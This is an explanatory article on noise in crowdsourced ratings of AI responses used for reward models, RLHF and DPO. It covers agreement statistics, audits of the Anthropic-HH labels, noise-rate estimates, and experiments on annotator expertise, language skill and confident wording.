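# Noise in crowdsourced ratings of AI responses, and how a trained model can reduce it

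## How people rate AI responses and how the ratings are used

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece in a vast collection of documents, much of it from the internet. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, point out that this stage may not teach the model to follow a person's intentions, and that the model picks up toxic, biased and false material from the documents. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which people judge the model's responses and developers use the judgements as training data.

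An annotator is a person who makes these judgements. Some projects hire a few dozen annotators and work closely with them. Others recruit large numbers of crowd annotators, often without specialist training, through a contractor or a volunteer project. Annotators make mistakes. Label noise is the difference between the label an annotator records and the label that a stated standard, such as the task's written guidelines, would give. Without a standard, there is no way to tell which annotator is wrong when two disagree.

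### From a prompt to a label

Suppose a user asks a model why eggs take longer to boil in the mountains. This question is the prompt, and the developers have the model write two responses to it. Response A explains in two sentences that air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature and the egg cooks more slowly. Response B says in three fluent paragraphs that the cold mountain air chills the shell. Only A is correct, but an annotator who doesn't know the physics could easily believe B.

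One way to label the pair is to give each response its own score, called a rating, usually on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines that the chip maker NVIDIA gave its annotators, which describe each point from 0 to 4. A 4 for helpfulness means that the response is "extremely helpful and completely aligned with the spirit" of the request. A 3 means that it has some room for improvement, a 2 that it helps in part but misses the user's overall goal, a 1 that it is usable only in a small way, and a 0 that it misses the point completely. On this scale, A probably deserves a 3 because it is correct but brief, and B probably deserves a 0 or a 1.

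Helpfulness is one attribute, or rated property, of a response. NVIDIA's annotators also scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Volunteers in Open Assistant, an earlier public project, rated quality, creativity and humour, among other things. More correctness is always better, but a high score for verbosity or humour doesn't by itself mean that a response is good.

Instead of rating each response, annotators can choose between two responses, and a preference label records their choice. Jiang and colleagues say that comparisons come naturally to people but carry less information than absolute scores, which are harder to collect. For example, the label is the same whether the chosen response is excellent or only less bad than the other.

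The number of pairs to compare also grows faster than the number of responses to rate. Four responses to one prompt need four ratings but make six pairs, and nine responses make 36. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, gave this growth as a reason for asking annotators to rate every response independently. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instead had annotators from a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at once, and each ranking supplied all the pairs. HelpSteer2 mixed the two formats. Annotators still gave scores but rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, because Wang and colleagues had found that the scores then better reflected the gap between the two.

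In either format, the annotator judges on behalf of the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what that person wanted, and acknowledged that a contractor's reading might differ from what the writer intended.

### From labels to a trained model

Nobody can read every response that a model produces during training, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. When the labels are ratings, the reward model learns directly to predict the scores that annotators gave. The HelpSteer2 reward model outputs five numbers, one for each attribute.

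Preference labels contain no score to predict. Developers commonly turn to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in the form that language-model training uses. If the reward model gives the two responses the rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

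Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen, while a response whose reward is two points higher than the other's has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula also shows how much a mistaken label can affect training. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. A label favouring A widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, the probability the model gave to B being preferred, while a label favouring B narrows it with a strength of 0.88. At that point, offsetting one wrong label takes about seven correct labels on comparable pairs.

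Three methods turn such data into a better language model:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the model's training on examples of good responses, which annotators often write themselves. The model learns to produce similar text, and the basic method needs no scores.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method's appeal to the difficulty of specifying by hand what counts as success.
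- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on preference labels, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to the starting version. The loss is the Bradley–Terry one with the language model's own probabilities standing in for the rewards, so a mistaken label pulls in the same lopsided way.

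To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with human rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning. In that last step, the reward model scores new responses in place of the annotators, so any mistaken preference it has learned affects the scores of responses that no annotator has checked.

### The SteerLM claim

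One proposal for dealing with the noise is to train a model on the human labels and use its predictions in their place. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for doing this with what they call an attribute prediction model, which predicts several attribute scores for a response. Citing earlier papers, they listed four faults in crowdsourced labels: annotators misread the instructions, lack the expertise or education to judge a response, have a limited command of the language, and differ in how strict they are about giving a full score. They held that a trained predictor can mitigate all four by "denoising the human-annotated attributes and calibrating scores across annotators". Because the predictor learns from the same faulty ratings it is meant to improve on, whether it can do so depends a good deal on what kinds of errors they contain.

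Random error differs from annotator to annotator and averages out over many labels. Say the guidelines would give response A a 3, and five annotators give it 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3, because one was in a generous mood and another skimmed. The average is 3, and the slips have cancelled. (They cancel less neatly at the ends of the scale. When the right score is 4, a slip can only go down.)

Systematic error is error that many annotators share. Five people who do not know why water boils sooner at altitude might rate response B 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, for an average of 3.8, when the correct score under the guidelines is 0 or 1. Another hundred ratings from similar people would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong score.

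In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI team compared its annotators' preference labels with the researchers' own. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators matched 77% of the time. If every label had the same independent 72% chance of a match, a majority of three would match about 81% of the time, so taking the majority helped less than it would have in that case. The shortfall could come from mistakes that the annotators shared, a set of unusually hard comparisons, or inconsistency among the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

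Some of the four faults on the SteerLM list can cause either random or systematic errors. Misreading an instruction is a random error if one tired annotator does it, but a systematic error if the wording misleads nearly everyone. Annotators who lack expertise may make scattered guesses, which are random errors, or share a misconception, which leads to systematic ones.

The fourth fault is annotator miscalibration, which means that annotators require different levels of quality for the same score. We use the full term because "calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Two people who understand the physics and the task may agree that response A is correct but brief, yet one gives it a 4 because nothing in it is wrong, while the other keeps 4 for responses that nobody could improve. Dong and colleagues used "calibrating scores" in this sense.

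Calibration can also refer to the probabilities a model predicts. A reward model that scores response A two points above response B is in effect predicting an 88% probability that a person will choose A. Its probabilities are calibrated if people choose the favoured response in about 88% of the pairs where it predicts 88%. Calibration in this second sense does not prevent systematic error. If most annotators mistakenly prefer B, a perfectly calibrated reward model will predict this preference and give B the higher reward.

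### Measuring agreement

Developers seldom have a set of correct labels to check against, so they usually report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often annotators give the same item the same label, or how close their labels are. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 73% agreement in its main evaluations.

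Percentages flatter the annotators, since two people who flipped coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement that chance alone would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. If each annotator picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.50, and 73% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. So the annotators achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

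Kappa depends on how common each label is. If both annotators picked the first response 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of the items (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 73% agreement would yield a kappa of only 0.16. Kappas from two datasets are therefore not directly comparable when one has more lopsided labels than the other.

Plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between 3 and 4 as much as one between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues used quadratic weighting for HelpSteer2 to avoid this. With quadratic weighting, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the difference divided by the square of the largest possible difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, the penalty is 1/16 for a difference of one point, 4/16 for two, 9/16 for three and 1 for four. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

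A small invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Two annotators rate ten responses, and each uses all five scores twice. They agree on six responses and differ on four. Plain kappa is 0.50 however large those four differences are. With quadratic weights, the average penalty expected by chance is 0.25. If each of the four differences is one point, the observed average penalty is 0.025 and weighted kappa is 0.90. If each is four points, the observed average penalty is 0.40 and weighted kappa falls to −0.60.

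The weighting suits most purposes, but it has a side effect that matters for the SteerLM claim. When annotators have different standards for a full score, they mostly disagree over whether to give a 3 or a 4, and quadratic weights penalize that disagreement only lightly. A dataset can therefore have a high weighted kappa while its annotators still differ over what earns a 4.

No version of kappa can show that the labels are correct. Two annotators who err independently and each pick the better response 84% of the time are both right or both wrong on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the pairs, so they agree on that share. If they each picked the worse response 84% of the time instead, they would agree just as often, and their kappa would still be 0.46. Annotators are unlikely to be that bad across a whole dataset, but a crowd may well come close on questions like the one about eggs.

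The same problem affects tests of the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against relying on the annotators who labelled the training data to evaluate the model as well, because a good score from them shows that the model has learned their judgements, not whether those judgements capture what the developers care about.

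## What audits of existing ratings find

Dong and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the Open Assistant dataset as their source for three of the four faults they list (misread instructions, lack of expertise and limited command of the language). For the fourth, uneven strictness about awarding full scores, they cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and a paper from the AI company Anthropic. All three papers are first-hand accounts of large labelling projects, but they support the list less firmly than the citations suggest.

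### The Open Assistant volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversations that more than 13,500 volunteers built through a website. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote the prompts and most of the assistant's replies, so the ratings are largely of text written by other people rather than by a model.

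Volunteers built each conversation in small steps. One wrote an opening prompt, and several others judged whether to keep it. Others then wrote competing replies, which further volunteers labelled and ranked. Labellers marked whether each reply was spam and whether it broke a rule (for example, by containing hate speech or being in the wrong language), and they rated its quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales.

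The published settings call for three reviews of each reply and three rankings of each set of replies. Because people's preferences varied so much, Köpf and colleagues merged the rankings with a voting rule that takes the pairwise results from most to least lopsided and skips any that would contradict the ranking built so far.

Under Open Assistant's written guidelines, volunteers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when judging quality, look up claims they weren't sure of, and skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was correct. The last rule should keep out some labels from people who know they lack the expertise, but not from people who are confidently wrong. The guidelines also name only the two ends of each scale, such as "low quality" and "high quality", and explain the attribute with a question or two. Volunteers had to decide for themselves what separated a 4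 from a 5, whereas NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 described every point on the scale.

To encourage good work, the organisers gave points for completed tasks and published leaderboards. Volunteers earned more points for a reply if others ranked it highly and lost points if others marked it as spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users whose contributions drew the most complaints and down-votes, and they could delete anything a user posted. This seems to have worked against abuse. An automatic toxicity detector gave deleted messages an average toxicity of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for the messages that stayed. But the scheme mainly addressed what people wrote, so someone who wrote nothing objectionable and rated carelessly would have been hard to spot.

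A small number of users also contributed a large share of the data. Köpf and colleagues worry that this gives too much weight to those users' values and interests. The imbalance is a problem for the scores too. If one very active volunteer gives full marks freely, that habit affects thousands of ratings, and three reviews per reply may not dilute it much.

Misread instructions, lack of expertise and weak language skills are all plausible causes of wrong ratings in a project like this one, but their paper doesn't measure any of them or count wrong ratings, by cause or in total. The closest evidence on misread instructions is a survey of 270 volunteers, in which 81% agreed that the website made clear what to do and 8% disagreed. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so the sample favours active and satisfied contributors. People who have misunderstood a task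 also often believe it was clear. The survey offers some evidence on expertise, showing that volunteers' levels of education varied widely. Köpf and colleagues report no test of how well volunteers read the languages they rated in.

### The evidence behind the other citations

The citations for uneven full scores are even weaker. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd annotators talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Because the data described are choices, they can't show whether some annotators were stricter than others about giving a full score. The paper does document a related source of variation, since the researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Annotators were therefore bound to apply different standards, and there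 was no written rule for judging any of them mistaken.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings, which are also unaffected by an annotator's overall strictness. An annotator who thinks every response is mediocre can still rank them in the same order as a more generous colleague. The annotators who supplied the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that they had been screened in a way that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. A separate group who supplied no training data agreed slightly more often, on 77.3% of comparisons. These figures show that annotators often disagree, but not that strictness is the reason.

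Other projects come closer to isolating a cause. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful responses, 70 full-time annotators at first disagreed with the research team about what counted as harmless, including whether an incorrect answer could be harmless and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers concluded that their own criteria had been too simple. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after they changed their approach, and over two months it rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The project also required 90% agreement before accepting a batch, so clearer criteria may not explain the whole increase. Still, this is reasonable evidence that instructions cause noise, as much because of how researchers write them as how annotators read them.

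Studies of rating noise usually offer annotators' lack of expertise as a possible cause without testing it. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowd annotators rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. Each annotator's agreement with the average of the others was low, at 0.32 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect. When the researchers reviewed cases where the crowd and an AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI. They suggested that annotators "perhaps" had limited knowledge or spent little time on the task, but did not test either explanation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lists fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise as sources of noise, and supports the list with citations.

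Removing all these causes would not bring agreement to 100%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

### Eight reward models against Anthropic's labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough audit, and it starts from the labels and works back to the causes of noise. It examines Anthropic-HH, a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected. The dataset has a "helpful" part and a "harmless" part, and each item pairs a chosen response with a rejected one.

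Yeh and colleagues had eight high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, score both responses in every pair. A model agrees with the human label if it gives the chosen response the higher reward. All eight models agreed with 37.1% of the labels, four to seven agreed with 37.2%, one to three agreed with 18.7%, and none agreed with 7.1%. The last two groups, where at most three models agreed with the label, make up about 26% of the labels, which is the study's headline figure. This share was much higher in the harmless part (39%) than in the helpful part (21%).

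The 26% could be higher or lower than the true error rate. The reward models learned from earlier labels and may share biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers, which can make a correct human label look wrong. At least six of the eight trained on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4. Yeh and colleagues argue that outside models are less likely to have absorbed the errors in the data under audit, but their appendix shows that at least five of the eight had trained on Anthropic-HH. That overlap probably lowers the figure, since a model that has learned from a wrong label is more likely to agree with it.

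As a human check, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups, half from each part of the dataset, and had three new annotators each judge all 160, for 480 annotations. For each pair, the annotators said whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and explained their answer. Like the original crowd, they received no strict definition of "better".

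The new annotators' judgements followed the reward models' fairly well. They agreed with the original label more often when more of the models did, and mostly preferred the rejected response when none did. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rejected response suggests a large dog bed and some toys, while the chosen one advises talking to the dog to find out what it needs. This check is the best evidence that the reward models had found real mistakes, though it covers only 40 pairs per group.

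Yeh and colleagues then read three kinds of problem cases and sorted them by source. In the first, all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted the pair's label. In the second, the majority thought both responses were bad. In the third, the new annotators disagreed among themselves.

| Source | Label contradicted by all eight models | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
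|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the 64% is a share of a few dozen cases at most. Even among labels that all eight models and at least two of three people had rejected, more than a third were not plain mistakes. If the 64% held for every label that all eight models contradicted, these plain mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset (0.64 × 7.1%). The remaining groups no doubt contain others, but the audit was less suited to finding them there.

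The term "mislabelling" also describes an error without giving its cause. In one of the study's examples, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for "any others". The chosen response talks about board games without naming one, while the rejected response suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. The annotator may have misread the conversation, rushed, struggled with the English or clicked the wrong button. The label would be the same in each case, so the audit cannot distinguish between three of the SteerLM causes.

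For the harmless part, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to choose the *more* harmful response, the reverse of the helpful task, so anyone who forgot this would have recorded the wrong label. All eight models contradicted 8.0% of the labels in the harmless part and 6.8% in the helpful part. The small gap suggests that such mistakes were either rare or caught before release.

Of the sources of disagreement in the audit, differing thresholds, the largest in the last column, are the closest to annotator miscalibration. The annotators saw the same strengths and weaknesses but disagreed about how much they mattered. Given two responses with poor advice on keeping cool, one annotator might mark both as bad while another likes the wording of one enough to prefer it. However, the 37% figure comes from three new annotators who had four options, and nobody in the study scored responses on a scale.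 The original crowd had to pick a response, and Yeh and colleagues argue that this choice was largely arbitrary when both were poor.

### Flipping, keeping and removing labels

Yeh and colleagues turned these findings into a cleaning rule that needs no further human labels. It has three parts:

- If none of the eight models agrees with a label, flip it, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one.
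- If between one and three agree and the pair comes from the harmless part, remove the pair, because both responses are often bad.
- Keep everything else, including the subjective cases, to preserve real differences in taste.

By the study's percentages, the rule flips about 7% of the dataset and removes roughly another 8%. Yeh and colleagues' table shows that human mistakes made up 64% of the cases they coded in the group that no model agreed with. In defending the flipping, they mistakenly reverse this and say that 64% of human mistakes fall in that group. The share of all mistakes that fall in the group can't be calculated from their sample.

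They then used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, on the cleaned data and another on the original data. Both answered the same 100 prompts from the dataset's test set, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the answers. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 77% of the prompts. The figure was between 71% and 73% with three other methods of training on preference labels. These results are encouraging, but 100 prompts leave a margin of error of about eight points either way, and counting ties as successes hides how often the cleaned data produced a better answer.

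A second test used the full test set and a ninth reward model as the judge. The average rewards show which part of the cleaning mattered most:

| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 5.30 |
| Flip labels that no model agreed with | 6.00 |
| The full flip, keep and remove rule | 7.32 |
| Flip all labels that at most three models agreed with | 7.40 |
| Remove the 10% of pairs with the weakest preference, according to models trained on the same data | 5.80 |
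| Flip the same 10% | 5.41 |

Flipping the labels that no model agreed with accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from dropping pairs in the harmless part, many of which contained no good response. A cruder rule, which flips every label that at most three models agreed with, regardless of why the others disagreed, did slightly better than the careful one.

This evaluation is circular because eight reward models decided which labels to change and a ninth scored the outcome. A language model trained on labels that match the first eight will probably score well with the ninth if it resembles them, whether or not people would like the language model's answers more. A third result may have the same problem. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on the original data predicts 72% of the preferences in its test set, and one trained on cleaned data predicts 83%.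 If the rule had also cleaned the second model's test set, some of that gain would be automatic, because labels corrected by reward models are easier for a model to predict. GPT-4o is a more independent judge, but no person compared the finished models in any of these tests.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to SteerLM. For these, Yeh and colleagues trained eight models on Anthropic-HH and used their scores to find doubtful labels in the same dataset. SteerLM's predictor is in a similar position. Cleaning the data this way barely raised the reward. The comparison with the other rows is not quite fair, because this method changed less of the data and its models had less in common with the judge. Even so, the result suggests that much of the benefit in the other rows came from information the outside models had learned elsewhere.

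### Estimates of the noise rate

The earlier example, in which 73% agreement went with 84% accuracy, gives one estimate of how many labels are wrong: about 16%. For any rate of agreement a, the accuracy p of two equally accurate annotators who err independently is:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The estimate depends on its assumptions, but the disagreement rate gives a lower bound on the error rate. When two people disagree about which of two responses is better, exactly one of them is wrong, if there is a right answer. Disagreement on 27% of pairs therefore means that their error rates average at least 13.5%.

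Annotators can agree on 73% of pairs even when 27% of their labels are wrong. This would happen if they could only guess on 54% of the pairs and were always right on the other 46%. If they also made the same mistakes as each other, even more labels would be wrong at the same rate of agreement, so that rate does not put a ceiling on the share of wrong labels.

Error rates also depend on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of their hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and one by a person. By the formula, these rates imply that the same people doing the same task had an error rate of 23% on the hardest comparisons and 11% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons first, agreement reached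 about 95%. Some of that increase may be people giving way to each other, but it suggests that many of the original disagreements were slips or differences of reading that a conversation could settle.

Pan and colleagues estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence. The classifier learns from the dataset's own labels, but it normally predicts each label without having trained on it. Pan and colleagues used the estimates to decide how much data SelectiveRM, their method for training reward models, should leave out.

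| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic-HH | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

One group of annotators is unlikely to have been wrong more than ten times as often as another. The format of the data probably explains much of the gap. Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge one response at a time, with each response labeled good or bad. HelpSteer suits this approach because every response has its own score. They split the scores at the median, so a one-point difference between two annotators disappears if both scores fall on the same side.

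Anthropic-HH records only which of two responses an annotator preferred. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the number of pairs in the public training set, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair and labeled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Suppose two responses both explain correctly why eggs cook slowly in the mountains, and an annotator rightly picks the clearer one. The other is labeled bad even though it is correct. In the next pair, the annotator prefers a vague response to a false one, so the vague one is labeled good. A classifier that scores each response on its own will give both labels a low probability, and Cleanlab may flag them although the annotator made no mistake.

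The preferences in SHP come from votes on Reddit comments. Voters had no guidelines, and a comment's score depends partly on when it appeared and who saw it. Guesses between two equally common labels are wrong half the time, so a flagged share of 48% is close to what we would expect if the classifier could hardly predict the labels at all. That share is therefore little evidence of whether the voters chose badly.

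Estimates of label noise in Anthropic-HH alone range from 7% to 39%, with 26% in between. The 7% includes only labels that all eight of Yeh and colleagues' models contradict. It has some human support, because the new annotators mostly agreed with the models on those pairs. The 26% and 39% include close calls and pairs of bad responses as well as mistakes, and the 39% probably also reflects the effect of splitting the pairs.

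HelpSteer's 3.6% also doesn't show that systematic error is rare. If most annotators gave high scores to fluent but false physics explanations, the classifier would learn to predict those scores, and Cleanlab would be more likely to flag an annotator who knew the physics and gave a 0.

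## Tests of expertise, language skill and understanding of the task

Auditors start with a doubtful label and have to guess what caused it. Experiments can get closer to the cause because researchers choose who rates the responses and what the raters see.

Suppose three annotators choose the false explanation of why eggs cook slowly in the mountains. The first thought the task was to pick the more engaging answer, the second understood the task but didn't know the physics, and the third clicked on the longer response without reading either. Their labels are identical, but clearer guidelines would help only the first annotator.

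### Trained annotators and the general public

An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of AI responses. One group was made up of highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of specialised training, and the other was hired from the general public. Both groups saw the same prompts, on subjects such as general knowledge, logical reasoning and mathematics, and the same responses, all from one language model. For each pair, they said whether response 1 was better than response 2, worse or equally good.

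The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner. When Yan and colleagues left out ties, the groups agreed on 77% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the researchers seem to have left out only one group's ties. So when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92% of the time.

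Many preference datasets do not allow ties. If both groups had been forced to choose, and had guessed whenever they saw no difference, by these figures they would have agreed on roughly 74% of the pairs, close to the 73% agreement in OpenAI's projects. An agreement rate in the low seventies can therefore come mostly from pairs whose responses are close in quality, even without a large gap in expertise.

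The appendix also doesn't report how often two trained annotators agreed with each other, which we would need to know to measure the effect of training. The researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. If the trained staff were no more consistent than that, we could learn very little from the 70% about the effect of the general public's lack of training.

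One weak sign that the training helped comes from GPT-4's judgments of 85 pairs, which Yan and colleagues selected mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 agreed with the trained staff on 64% of the pairs and with the general public on 44%. The trained staff may have been right more often, or they may just have favored the same kinds of responses as GPT-4. Yan and colleagues also compared the 64% with the 70% to argue that AI annotators match experts less well than people do. That comparison is unfair because GPT-4 was judging pairs picked for being contentious.

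### When annotators misread the guidelines

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of annotator on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Recognizing that a diner disliked the soup takes no special knowledge, but the task had detailed rules about how to record it, so the study mostly tests whether annotators understood and followed the rules.

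In the easier version, annotators listed the topics judged in each sentence (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether each judgement was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words referring to each topic. The researchers split the sentences into batches of 200, and three crowd workers and three students labelled each batch. Google's Gemma 3 language model labelled every sentence five times. In all three cases, a majority vote decided the final labels. The expert was a single doctoral student who revised existing labels.

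Donhauser and colleagues then trained the same models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences, which two experienced annotators had labelled and discussed. The table shows the results for one model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. All the figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high when two sets of labels mostly contain the same items.

| Annotators | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, easier task | Trained model, harder task |
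|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | only one annotator | only one annotator | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The students' agreement was low on the easier task because two of them thought they had to give every topic a label. When a sentence mentioned only the food and the service, they marked ambience and price as neutral instead of leaving them blank. In two of the five batches, agreement among the students fell to about 50, compared with 82 to 85 in the others.

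Even so, the model trained on the students' labels did as well as the one trained on the crowd workers'. Apparently, one student in each of the two batches was confused, and the other two outvoted them. Each confused student made the same mistake repeatedly, but because the others didn't share it, the vote removed it as it would a random error. If the guidelines had led two of the three students to make the same mistake, the vote would have kept it. Donhauser and colleagues added a warning to the crowd workers' screen to prevent similar misreadings, so the crowd had slightly better instructions than the students.

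On the harder task, the crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long or only fragments, or split one phrase into several. Voting helps less with these errors, because there is no majority when three people mark three different phrases. The crowd's final dataset contained noticeably fewer labels than the expert's, and the model trained on it scored six points lower.

Some of the expert's advantage may come from familiarity with the dataset's conventions. The doctoral student had helped curate the original labels, and in this study reviewed them rather than labelling from scratch, accepting 1,333, changing 92 and removing 10.

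High agreement does not guarantee good labels, because runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Gemma 3's five runs agreed almost perfectly with one another, yet its labels were no better for training this model than the crowd workers' on the easier task and only slightly better on the harder one.

### Language skill

Limited command of the language is the hardest fault on the SteerLM list to find evidence for, partly because researchers screen for it. Donhauser and colleagues, for example, recruited only German-speaking crowd workers living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. That is sensible if the aim is good labels, but the study therefore can't show how weak German would have affected the labels.

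A study of Swedish comes closer, although it did not involve AI responses. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022) asked 27 people who spoke Swedish as a second language and 23 professionals, such as teachers and language assessors, to judge how hard 180 Swedish expressions are to understand. The researchers divided the expressions into three sets of 60. Participants saw four expressions at a time and picked the easiest and the hardest. The researchers then combined these choices into a ranking for each group of participants.

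The learners' rankings were almost the same as those of the main group of professionals, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Their correlations with a separate group of three specialists in the European scale of language levels were a little lower, between 0.81 and 0.93. Part of this agreement comes from averaging, which hides differences between individual experts. When Alfter and colleagues compared the three specialists with one another, the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

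This is weak evidence that language skill doesn't matter. All but one of the learners rated their Swedish as intermediate or better, and the researchers wrote the instructions only in Swedish to keep beginners out. Participants could also click an expression to see a definition. Most importantly, second-language speakers know from experience which expressions are hard to learn. An annotator with limited English who has to check a long answer about tax law lacks this advantage and would probably do much worse.

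Even specialists could give quite different answers when the format of the task changed. Besides comparing the expressions by difficulty, the three specialists assigned each one directly to one of six levels, from beginner to advanced. They agreed on the exact level for only 13% to 22% of the expressions, and to within one level for 58% to 65%. One specialist's levels had correlations of about 0.9 with their own earlier rankings, but another's correlations dropped to between 0.5 and 0.6 on two of the three sets.

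### Confident wording and factual errors

People who read a language perfectly well can still misjudge what a response says. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, 1,500 responses in all. Some responses followed a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, some an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, and some no such instruction. (Two further instructions asked for simple or complex language.)

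Native English speakers recruited online marked each response for several kinds of error, including factual ones. Separate groups rated overall quality and assertiveness. The three researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves, or roughly 60 for each version, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, they found these rates of factual error:

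| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, about a fifth in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in authoritative ones. The crowd thought the authoritative responses were the most accurate of the three types, but the researchers found the most errors in them.

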